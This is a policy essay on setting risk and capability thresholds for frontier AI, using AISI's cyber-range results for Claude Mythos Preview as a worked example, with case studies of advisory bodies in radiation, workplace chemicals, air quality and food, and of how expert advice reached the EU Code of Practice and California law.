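A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm. In a typical example from the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 that a plant will kill a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In similar schemes with two thresholds, an operator whose risk falls between the two must keep reducing it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

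California's AI law sets part of a risk threshold. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without giving a probability, so two companies could follow the law while tolerating very different risks.

A risk threshold is only as useful as the estimates people compare with it. In American aviation, failures that prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Testers could never confirm this directly, because 95% confidence would require about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, which they know from long experience.

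Frontier AI has no comparable record. There have been few incidents to learn from, and developers don't understand well why their models fail. The evidence is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest, among other remedies, asking different assessors about different stages of a scenario, so that nobody can easily steer the overall risk estimate.

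They mainly propose working backwards from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. The decision-maker first sets the level of risk it will accept. Analysts then build a *risk model*, an account of the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers test their models against it. Because the risk estimates are poor, the authors want the risk threshold to inform the capability threshold without determining it. They recommend that companies start now, but consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable.

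The strongest reason to work in this order is that it prevents a company from looking at its results first and then deciding that the risk it has found is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also places the criteria for acceptable risk in a planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks. The 29-author review finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that some of its emerging safety practices may even undermine established risk management. Risk estimates were therefore probably still not reliable enough by early 2026 to justify a larger role for risk thresholds. Working backwards from acceptable risk to a capability threshold is still worthwhile, because a company that sets the threshold without a risk model is accepting some level of risk without knowing what it is.

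### From a simulated attack to a rule

AISI's network test can illustrate every step from a possible harm to a rule. Britain has no such rule, so every figure below that does not come from the test is invented.

The process starts with a *harm scenario*. For example, criminals who have already broken into part of a small company's network might use a model to take over the rest. The decision-maker should choose which kinds of harm to study, since that depends on what society most wants to prevent. Assessors should say how those harms could plausibly happen.

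Assessors cannot responsibly let a model attack real companies to see how many it can take over, so they need a measurable proxy. AISI built a practice network on which a full takeover requires 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

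A rule that applied once a model completed half the steps would have covered both models, but one that required success in half the attempts would have covered neither. Assessors should choose between these proxies, because the choice depends on how much damage an incomplete takeover does. But they should tell the decision-maker when another reasonable proxy would have changed the verdict.

AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt, roughly the amount of text it could read and write while working. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker with more money could probably get more out of it. The token budget, like other choices about testing effort, therefore belongs in the risk-assessment policy. A minister should say whether the rule is meant to address the threat from lone amateurs or well-funded gangs, and the assessors can then choose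 a budget to match.

They also have to test the right version. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics thought the alarm about Mythos exaggerated because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Such a comparison depends on which version of Mythos people mean. A rule would need to specify when a developer must submit a new version for testing.

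The assessors then make an *estimate with uncertainty*. They estimate that the true completion rate is 30% for the earlier checkpoint and 60% for the later one. Because there were so few attempts, the exact 95% intervals are wide, at about 7–65% and 26–88%.

The *link from capability to real harm* is much less certain than this. Suppose criminals get into 200 company networks a year and hand each one to the model, a quarter are as poorly defended as AISI's test network, and the model fails on all the others. At a completion rate of 30%, the model would take control of 15 networks a year (200 × 0.25 × 0.3).

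AISI's test supplies only the last of those three numbers. The practice network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Estimating the other two numbers is still assessment, but it requires knowledge of crime and company security that the people who run the tests may not have.

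The analysts should also subtract the takeovers that criminals would have managed anyway. Koessler and colleagues generally favour counting only the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they note that the baseline is hard to choose. If a developer compares its model with a world where competitors have already released similar ones, it will find that its own release adds little risk. Every developer can reason this way, even though their releases may add a great deal of risk when combined.

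The decision-maker sets the *tolerable level*. Suppose ministers think that the model's benefits justify up to 25 extra takeovers a year. There are 50 poorly defended networks in the example, so the model would reach that level at a completion rate of 50%, which becomes the capability threshold. If half of the 200 networks were poorly defended, the threshold would be 25%. If only a tenth were, a model that succeeded every time would take over just 20, and ministers would need no threshold. A single badly known number can therefore change the threshold or remove the need for one, which is a good reason to use such calculations as only one input when setting it.

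Science can't determine the figure of 25 either. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people that regulators elsewhere considered acceptable ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Differences between the regulated activities may explain part of this range, but most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits.

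The last step is the *rule*, which attaches a consequence to the threshold. In this example, if a model's completion rate is 50% or more, the developer may sell it only to vetted customers. The decision-maker writes the rule, ideally after asking the assessors whether anyone can apply it. The assessors would probably ask what to do when they can't tell whether a model's rate reaches 50%.

### What ten attempts can settle

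The results don't show whether either checkpoint of Mythos Preview has a true success rate above or below 50%, because 50% lies inside both intervals. For three completions in ten attempts, the exact interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. If the true rate were about 7%, the model would complete three or more of ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, and if it were about 65%, it would complete three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

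Ten attempts each are too few to show clearly that the later checkpoint is better at this attack. If the two were equally good, nine completions in twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. AISI had other grounds for calling the later checkpoint stronger. For example, it was the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

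So a rule of "50% or more" is incomplete unless it specifies which figure assessors should compare with 50%. A cautious rule would use the upper end of the interval and restrict any model whose rate might plausibly be that high. A permissive rule would use the lower end and restrict only models that almost certainly exceed the threshold. A rule could also ignore the interval and use the point estimate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded. The table applies each version to the two checkpoints. Its last two columns show how often each version would go wrong over many sets of ten attempts, for a model whose true rate is well below the threshold and for one whose true rate is well above it.

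| Figure compared with 50% | Earlier checkpoint (3 of 10) | Later checkpoint (6 of 10) | Chance of restricting a model with a true rate of 30% | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the 95% interval | Restricted | Restricted | 85% | Under 0.1% |
| Point estimate | Not restricted | Restricted | 15% | 5% |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | Not restricted | Not restricted | Under 0.1% | 85% |

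The test results are the same in every row, but both checkpoints, only one, or neither may be restricted. With ten attempts, the cautious rule restricts any model that succeeds at least twice, while the permissive rule restricts only those that succeed at least nine times. Whether a model with two to eight successes is restricted depends on which rule officials have chosen.

Statisticians can calculate the error rates in the last two columns, but they have no special authority to choose the row. That choice depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one, which is the problem of inductive risk. If a model's misuse could cause many deaths, a false alarm rate of 85% might be acceptable. The same rate would probably be absurd for a model that would mostly help defenders find flaws in their own systems. The EU has already made a choice of this kind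 for compute, by putting the burden on developers of models above 10^25 operations to show that their models do not pose systemic risk.

An assessor who chooses the row without telling anyone has in effect made part of the rule. Reporting that a model "did not reach the 50% threshold" after three successes in ten attempts would do this, because a minister could not tell from that phrase that the true rate may be 65%. The assessor should report the numbers of attempts and successes and the interval, and apply whichever version of the rule the decision-maker has fixed in advance.

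A result with no successes needs the same care. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, but a model with a true completion rate of 26% would also fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The upper bound on Opus 4.6's completion rate is therefore about 26% (with one-sided 95% confidence), so it might still succeed about one time in four.

Suppose officials wanted to be 95% confident that the model's success rate was below 5%. The assessors would need to see the model fail 59 times in a row, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is below 0.05. At AISI's maximum budget, those attempts could use 5.9 billion tokens. If the model succeeded even once, the assessors would need at least 93 attempts to support the same claim. A standard that required fewer attempts would reduce the cost of testing but provide weaker evidence of safety.

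More attempts would settle only some cases. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would put the upper end of the interval at about 40%, well below the 50% threshold, but sixty would still leave the lower end slightly under 50%. Classifying models close to a threshold is expensive, and officials may do better to decide beforehand how to treat them than to keep paying for runs.

Extra attempts on the same practice network show more precisely how often a model can take over that network, but they don't show how it would do on a different network or against people trying to stop it. After a few dozen runs, assessors would probably learn more from building a second, defended network than from running the first one again. AISI is developing tests with active defences.

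There is another reason to use harder tests. In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt, even though AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Once several models score close to 100%, assessors can't use the test to tell which is more dangerous, and a threshold tied to it would treat them all alike. If ministers fix the tolerable level of harm in the rule and leave the choice of test to the assessors, the assessors can replace a test that has become too easy without ministers having to revisit that level. They would have to recalculate the capability threshold each time, though, because a 50% completion rate on a defended network would indicate far more danger than the same rate on an undefended one.

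## Have advisers without legal powers shaped standards in other fields?

For decades, radiation protection has worked on the principle that somebody sets a tolerable level of harm and experts translate it into something measurable. Those experts cannot compel governments or companies to act, but most countries have put their numbers into law. Advisers on workplace chemicals, air pollution and food have also lacked binding powers, and their results have been more mixed.

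### Radiation: a charity's limits in national law

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly set up in 1955, reviews research on what radiation does to people. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) uses that research to recommend dose limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency writes the recommendations into international safety standards, and governments turn them into law.

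The ICRP is a registered charity that dates from a congress of radiologists in 1928, and it selects its own members. The ICRP claims in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* that virtually all national regulations and international standards in the field follow its advice. The history of American regulation largely supports this claim. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, rewrote its rules in 1991 around the ICRP's 1977 recommendations.

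Much of the evidence on radiation risk comes from a long-running study of atomic bomb survivors in Japan. Nuclear companies don't own these data and can't withhold them. Among the survivors, the risk of solid cancers rises roughly in proportion to dose, down to about 100 millisieverts (mSv). Below that, the extra cancers are too few to distinguish from the solid cancers that would kill 20% of Americans anyway. If a dose raised that figure to 20.08%, researchers would need about 4 million exposed people and 4 million unexposed people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

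The ICRP therefore assumes that the risk stays proportional at low doses, which specialists call the linear no-threshold model. On this assumption it estimates the *detriment*, a measure that combines fatal cancers with a weighted allowance for non-fatal cancers and heritable disease. The figure is around 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv) for the whole population and roughly 4% for adult workers, since children are more sensitive. The ICRP recommends that workers receive no more than 20 mSv a year on average, so a year at the limit adds a risk of

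0.02 Sv × 0.04 per Sv = 0.0008, or about 8 in 10,000.

Most of that harm would appear years or decades later. Forty years at the limit would add up to about 3.2%, although few workers come near the limit. The calculation is also for a standardised person, and the ICRP warns against using it to work out what happened to a particular individual.

When the ICRP recommended the limit, it judged that a risk of 8 in 10,000 was acceptable, which no study of bomb survivors can show. The ICRP is a charity, and it did some of the risk management for every government that copied the limit. It has since become more open about such judgements, and held two rounds of public consultation before its 2007 recommendations. Those recommendations were also the first to mention considering the views of the people affected when deciding how much protection is enough.

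Governments can still reject an advisory body's recommendations. Around 1990, the ICRP lowered its recommended limit from 50 mSv a year to 20 mSv averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. The United States kept 50, which on the same arithmetic means a risk of about 20 in 10,000 for a year at the limit. In its July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC says it declined the lower limit in 1991 because of its experience as a regulator. In 2012 its commissioners also rejected a staff proposal to start work on a reduction. The country faced no obvious penalty for either decision.

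The 2026 proposal is a harder test of the ICRP's influence, because it began with President Trump, who wanted different advice. In May 2025 he ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the principle that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under ALARA, operators must reduce workers' doses even below the limit if they can do so at reasonable cost. Trump wanted to quadruple nuclear power production, partly to supply data centres (Fortune, 2026).

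The NRC proposed dropping ALARA but keeping both the dose limits and the linear model. It had considered setting a dose below which the law would treat radiation as safe, but concluded that the evidence did not support one. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) adds that keeping the model makes the rule easier to defend in court. The NRC had reviewed the question between 2015 and 2021, when petitioners asked it to raise the limits for both workers and the public to 100 mSv, a hundredfold increase for the public. It refused, partly because no authoritative scientific advisory body supported the petitioners' claim that small doses are good for people.

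So the experts' estimate of the risk has survived better than their advice on how far to reduce it. The NRC complains that ALARA has no clear stopping point and that many companies spend more on reducing doses than the NRC's benchmark recommends. It seems fair for experts to estimate a very small risk and for an accountable government to decide how much to spend on avoiding it, even if the expected savings here are modest, at about $9.5 million a year for the industry.

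### Workplace chemicals: advice from the companies' own files

American limits on chemicals in factory air came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association founded by government health officials. From 1946, its committee issued yearly lists of *threshold limit values*, the concentrations at which it believed nearly all workers could work day after day without harm. The association had no power to make factories follow them.

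In 1970 Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) needed rules quickly. The Act let it adopt existing federal standards without the usual hearings. The association's 1968 list of exposure limits counted as one because it already applied to government contractors. In 1971 OSHA made about 400 of these advisory limits binding on employers across the country.

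The limits were much weaker than their new legal status implied. Before 1971, government scientists had little access to factories, and companies held most of the information about exposure and illness there, so the committee had to ask them for it. In 1969 its chairman, the government toxicologist Herbert Stokinger, called the chemical industry's contributions "pathetic".

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed the association's published justification for each limit. They found that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 of just under 600 substances, and was the only basis for 15 of them. They then tried to obtain the originals and found written copies of far fewer than half. Dow Chemical supplied nothing on any of the 33 chemicals it was asked about. Stokinger told them that some of the information had reached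 the committee by telephone.

Companies also had people on the committee. A toxicologist from Dow took part as a liaison member from 1970, and an industrial hygienist from DuPont joined in 1972. They and a colleague from Dow took the lead in writing the justification for many limits, including limits on products their employers sold. Hervey Elkins, a long-serving member, complained when he retired in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits well above the levels their companies used in their own plants.

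This evidence doesn't bear directly on the limits that OSHA adopted, because Castleman and Ziem examined the 1986 edition of the justifications, and the company representatives arrived after the 1968 list was complete. The two also acknowledge that other reviewers might have drawn up a slightly different list of 104. But there are earlier signs of the same problem. In *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) quote a 1966 DuPont memo on the importance of reporting data to the association, particularly where the company thought a limit was too low. A committee that receives data mainly when companies think a limit is too strict will tend to loosen its limits, even if all the data are accurate. Egilman and Reinert, in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value*, conclude that the asbestos limit was known to be inadequate when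 the association first proposed it.

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits against the human studies that the association had cited in 1976, from which they extracted 158 pairs of figures for exposure and harm. Most of the studies of people at or below the limit had found some adverse effects. The limits matched the exposures in the studies much more closely than they matched the harm, which suggests that the committee had often chosen levels that factories were already achieving. A list of such levels is a useful guide to ordinary practice, but the term "threshold limit value" implies a level below which exposure does no harm.

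OSHA's decision to adopt the list was still defensible in 1971, because the alternative for most workers was no enforceable limit. The larger mistake was having no workable way to replace it. In 1989 OSHA tried to tighten or introduce limits for more than 370 substances at once, again relying heavily on the association. A federal appeals court struck down all the new limits in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the risk was significant and the new limit was feasible. Most of the 1971 limits are still in force. The association has since revised many of its recommendations, but employers have no general duty to follow the newer ones.

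### Air quality: advisers whom the regulator must answer

The Clean Air Act gives scientific advisers a much stronger position. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common air pollutants, review the limits every five years, and consult the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of seven independent experts. The committee can't set a limit. But if the EPA rejects its recommendation, the EPA must explain why, and anyone affected can ask a court to review the explanation. British ministers have a comparable duty to answer the Climate Change Committee.

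The main studies of air pollution compare death rates and illness between cities, or between days in the same city. Universities and health charities did much of this research, using readings from air monitors. Power companies can't stop researchers from measuring the air, though they can dispute the results.

In 2006 the EPA revised its limits on fine particles, which are no more than 2.5 micrometres across and come mostly from burning fuel. It cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre but left the annual limit at 15, although its advisory committee had recommended 13 to 14. Some studies had found that people became ill after a few days of pollution even in cities with annual averages below 15. The committee also pointed out that some cities had fairly high annual averages but rarely had a day above 35, so the stricter daily limit would do almost nothing for people there.

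States and environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* in February 2009. The judges explained that courts defer heavily to the EPA on scientific questions. But the EPA had not disputed the committee's account of the short-term studies. It had said only that it thought those studies were a more appropriate basis for the daily limit. The court found this inadequate and told the EPA to reconsider. It also found that the EPA had been too quick to dismiss two studies linking fine particles to reduced lung function in children.

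The judges did not decide that 13 or 14 was correct, and they might have upheld 15 if the EPA had argued for it better. The committee's advice mattered because it had put a specific objection on the record, which the EPA failed to answer. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) likewise concludes that independent advisers carry weight in court even when politicians overrule them. The committee sent the EPA another letter in late September 2006, shortly after the head of the agency had signed the rule, but the court refused to consider it because it had not been part of the record.

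The court left the limit at 15 to provide some protection while the EPA reconsidered it, according to McGuireWoods' *DC Circuit Remands USEPA’s 2006 PM2.5 NAAQS* (2009). The EPA lowered it to 12 in December 2012, more than six years after the committee's advice, and to 9 in 2024. The 2006 review had also finished late, and only after environmental groups sued over the missed deadline.

The arrangement also has a weakness, because the head of the EPA chooses the committee's members. A duty to respond to advisers constrains an official much less if that official can replace them with people who already agree. In January 2025, the incoming administration dismissed every member of the committee.

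### Food: one vote from a tie

The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives advises the Codex Alimentarius Commission on additives and veterinary drugs. The World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization convene the committee's independent experts, who have no vote on the Commission's food standards. Member governments normally adopt the standards by agreement. Codex standards don't bind countries directly, but the World Trade Organization presumes national rules that follow them are lawful. A country with a stricter rule may have to defend it with its own risk assessment.

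Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. The experts judged its residues in meat to be safe in 2004 and confirmed this in 2006 and 2010, according to Pig Progress' *Codex approves standard for ractopamine use in pigs and cattle*. They had set an acceptable daily intake of up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, which is 60 micrograms for a person who weighs 60 kg. The proposed limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Someone who ate 300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver and 50 g of kidney in a day, all at the limit, would take in

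(0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 40) + (0.05 × 90) = 11.5 micrograms

of the drug itself, leaving out its breakdown products. On these figures the margin looks comfortable.

The difficulty was the acceptable intake, which depended heavily on an experiment with six healthy men. Even if none of six people reacts to a dose, as many as 39% of the population might (with one-sided 95% confidence). The experts allowed for this by dividing the dose that had no effect by a safety factor of 50. *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) reports that the European Food Safety Authority thought the data too poor to support any acceptable intake. The manufacturer had supplied most of the data, as is normal for veterinary drugs, so independent scientists had little other data to assess.

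The proposal was stuck at the last of Codex's eight stages for four years from 2008. In July 2012 the members adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to the WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

Countries had reasons besides the science to support or oppose the limits, so the vote should not be read as a verdict on the science. According to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*, the limits were a victory for American, Brazilian and Canadian meat exporters and made it easier for their governments to challenge bans elsewhere. Many opponents objected to giving healthy animals drugs to make them grow, regardless of whether the residues harmed people. Governments that disliked the drug had a reason to fight the limits because Codex standards carried weight in trade law; otherwise, they could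 have ignored them.

The exporters won the vote, but it changed less than they had hoped. In October 2012 European agriculture ministers deplored the decision and stressed that the EU still prohibited growth promoters and the import of meat from animals treated with them, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012). China also kept its ban. In 2019 the meat companies Tyson and JBS told their American pig suppliers to stop using the drug despite the international finding that it was safe, largely because they wanted to sell pork to China.

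### When advice carries weight

The four advisers compare as follows.

| Field | Adviser's legal position | Main source of data | Who adopted the advice | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Charity with no legal powers | Atomic-bomb survivors and other health studies | International agencies and most governments | A charity chose the tolerable risk, and the US kept a higher limit |
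| Workplace chemicals | Private association with no legal powers | Often company reports, some of them unpublished | OSHA, almost wholesale, in 1971 | Weak limits became law and then stayed there |
| Air quality | Committee under the Clean Air Act, with a right to an answer | Independent health studies and air monitors | The EPA, in part and late | Years of delay, and members whom the regulator can dismiss |
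| Food (ractopamine) | Expert group with no vote | Mostly the manufacturer | Codex, by two votes | Major importers kept their bans |

Four well-known cases can't establish a general rule, because advisers that everybody ignored are less likely to become well known. But the cases do suggest what advice needs in order to shape standards.

An advisory body doesn't need the power to bind companies itself, but whoever adopts its advice does. The threshold limit values were only guidance for 25 years, until OSHA made them binding without any change in the science or in the association's status. Codex has less legal force because it can't lift a national ban.

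Advice is also harder to set aside when ignoring it has consequences. The EPA lost in court because it had a legal duty to answer its advisers. The NRC had no such duty to the ICRP and kept its higher limit for decades. But consequences don't always change a policy. In the 1990s the United States won a WTO case against the European ban on hormone-treated beef. The WTO then let it impose tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, but the EU kept the ban.

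Advisers need data that the assessed companies don't control if their advice is to deserve its influence. The chemical limits show that advice can have enormous influence without such data. An adviser with poor data and a powerful adopter may be worse than one with no adopter, because the law can preserve the adviser's mistakes long after the adviser has corrected them.

### Where frontier AI differs

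For outsiders seeking evidence, frontier AI looks more like workplace chemicals in the 1960s than like radiation. A developer holds the model, the record of how it was trained and most of what anyone knows about how customers use it. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas they can measure the air near a power station without asking its owner. Some developers publish their models' weights, the internal values needed to run them, but by then it is too late for an assessment to affect the release.

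AI assessors with access to a model can run experiments themselves and repeat them, which is an advantage over Stokinger's chemical committee, which often had to accept a company's summary of what had happened to its workers. AISI, for example, didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account of how often Mythos Preview could take over a practice network. But these results describe what a model can do, whereas radiation experts could start from actual cancers among survivors and estimate the risk at lower doses.

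Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster. The ICRP's estimate of cancer risk barely changed between 1990 and 2007, so its advice was still roughly right for a country that took 14 years to adopt it. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and within about a month there was a newer version to test.

The consequences of ignoring advice would therefore have to come sooner than they did in air quality. The court ruled more than two years after the EPA's decision on fine particles, and a stricter limit took nearly four more. The limit was worthwhile despite the delay, because people were breathing the same kind of particles in 2012 as in 2006. An AI developer that ignored a warning about a model might have replaced the model several times before a court ruled, and if the developer had published the weights, the court could not recall them.

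OSHA's experience is a good argument against copying the experts' current numbers into law, even though doing so would be quick. If a legislature wrote AISI's short cyber tasks into a statute and made them as hard to revise as the 1968 list, companies would soon have to run a test that was too easy for their models.

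## How does scientific advice reach AI standards?

Scientific advice can enter AI rules through documents that supplement a law, through government guidance, or through testers' private reports to developers. Legislators can avoid fixing a test in law by putting a general duty in the statute and leaving the method to a document that is easier to revise. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but leaves most of the details to a code of practice and, later, to formal technical standards. Other governments publish guidance that developers are free to ignore.

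It is hard to prove that an institute's advice shaped a rule. If the two are similar, the rule's writers may have followed the institute, or both may have followed another source. The best evidence is a citation of the advice in the rule, or a change made soon after a specific finding and because of it.

### Experts who drafted the rule

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the clearest case of experts without legal powers writing requirements for frontier developers. The Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern every developer of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter concerns only those whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead drafting of the safety chapter. They spent nine months on it and took comments from companies, civil society and other experts, according to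 their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Several of the nine people in charge had worked with advisory bodies or on the theory of thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three chairs, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Daniel Privitera was a lead writer of its first full edition. Nitarshan Rajkumar had helped found AISI while advising the British government. Markus Anderljung co-wrote Koessler and colleagues' 2024 paper on risk thresholds. They presumably used what they had learned from this work, though they didn't represent those bodies. That experience may matter more than formal letters of advice.

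In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask each signatory to write a framework that sets out in advance how it will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Before releasing a model, the signatory identifies and analyses the risks, then judges them by its own criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days.

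Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. In the first draft, quoted by The Decoder, the experts suggested the AI Office as one of the testers, but the final text lets developers appoint their own evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip this outside evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

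Developers don't have to sign the Code. For those that do, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to it, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises. The chapter's opening says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so AI Frontiers overstates the benefit when it says that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they obey the law. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 26 early signatories, while Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show in some other way that it does.

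The experts had this much influence because the Commission had asked for a text and the Act already contained duties for the text to explain. Their advice had less effect on matters the Commission had kept for itself. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had repeatedly told the AI Office they were drafting for only about 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to use its powers to limit the systemic-risk duties to roughly that many companies, for instance by raising the compute threshold. Nine months later, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold.

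The Code also gives other advisers a small role. When signatories list the risks a model could pose, they must take into account relevant information from the EU Scientific Panel and from any initiative that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. This is weaker than a duty to respond, because developers don't have to publish their reasons for disagreeing. Developers must also describe in their frameworks whether, and by what process, input from governments and other outsiders affects their decision to go ahead with a model. A company could comply by telling the AI Office that it has no such process.

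### Influence or a common source?

Three of the Code's four compulsory risks match the areas on which AISI concentrates its testing, and one of the institute's founders was a vice-chair. AISI may well have influenced the list, but the resemblance doesn't show that it did. Samwald and colleagues cite a different source, recital 110 of the AI Act, which mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. An even closer match is the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, whose four categories were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaigners, says that the drafters also took up feedback on earlier versions, and that the final Code covers a wider range of risks.

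California offers much better evidence that advisers without statutory powers can inform AI rules. After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on frontier models. The group had no powers. In June 2025 it recommended, among other things, more transparency from developers, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, contains all three, and its opening findings name the group. The academics had also argued for independent evaluation of models, which the law does not require. Because the group published its advice, we can see which parts legislators left out.

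### The formal standards bodies

Formal standards could eventually carry more legal weight in Europe than the Code. A company that follows a standard the Commission has requested and accepted does gain a presumption of conformity with the duties that the standard covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing such standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee has mostly worked on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than on frontier models. It missed its original deadline of April 2025, and later that year the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

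Scientists who advise on frontier models have no obvious way to contribute to this process. According to The Brussels Times, a separate Advisory Forum, not the EU Scientific Panel, is responsible for advising on standardisation. The forum includes academics as well as companies, campaigners and the standards bodies.

The worldwide equivalent is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It had published 31 AI standards by August 2024 and was working on another 35, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). They include standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. These standards are voluntary unless a law refers to them. The committee usually revises a standard only every five years, and most readers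 have to pay for a copy. Its members are national standards bodies, which generally know less about AI than AI safety institutes and rely on domestic experts, many of them from industry.

Fort argues that government institutes could correct some of this because they combine technical skill with a public mandate. She proposes three ways for them to take part and rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how many countries would see it as legitimate, and how much expertise it would have.

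| Fort's model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the US and its allies write standards together | High | Low | High | Tests and safety thresholds |
| The US, with or without its allies, negotiates with China | Medium | Medium | High | Procedures such as incident response |
| Institutes advise their countries' delegates to SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared terms and technical compatibility |

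Fort's ratings are her own judgements, but the limits she describes are real. An institute can't join SC 42 directly, because only one body represents each country. AISI would have to advise Britain's delegation or get one of its staff nominated as an expert. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff to write standards. Fort found that the institutes had so far played little part in SC 42's work.

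The three models can operate at the same time, and Fort suggests that the allied institutes could draft a standard quickly and later submit it to SC 42. This is sensible for test methods but less convincing for safety thresholds, which she assigns to the allies because they have similar values and attitudes to risk. The American government has since moved away from its partners on AI safety, and even close allies might disagree about how many cyberattacks to tolerate.

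### What the network of institutes agreed in 2026

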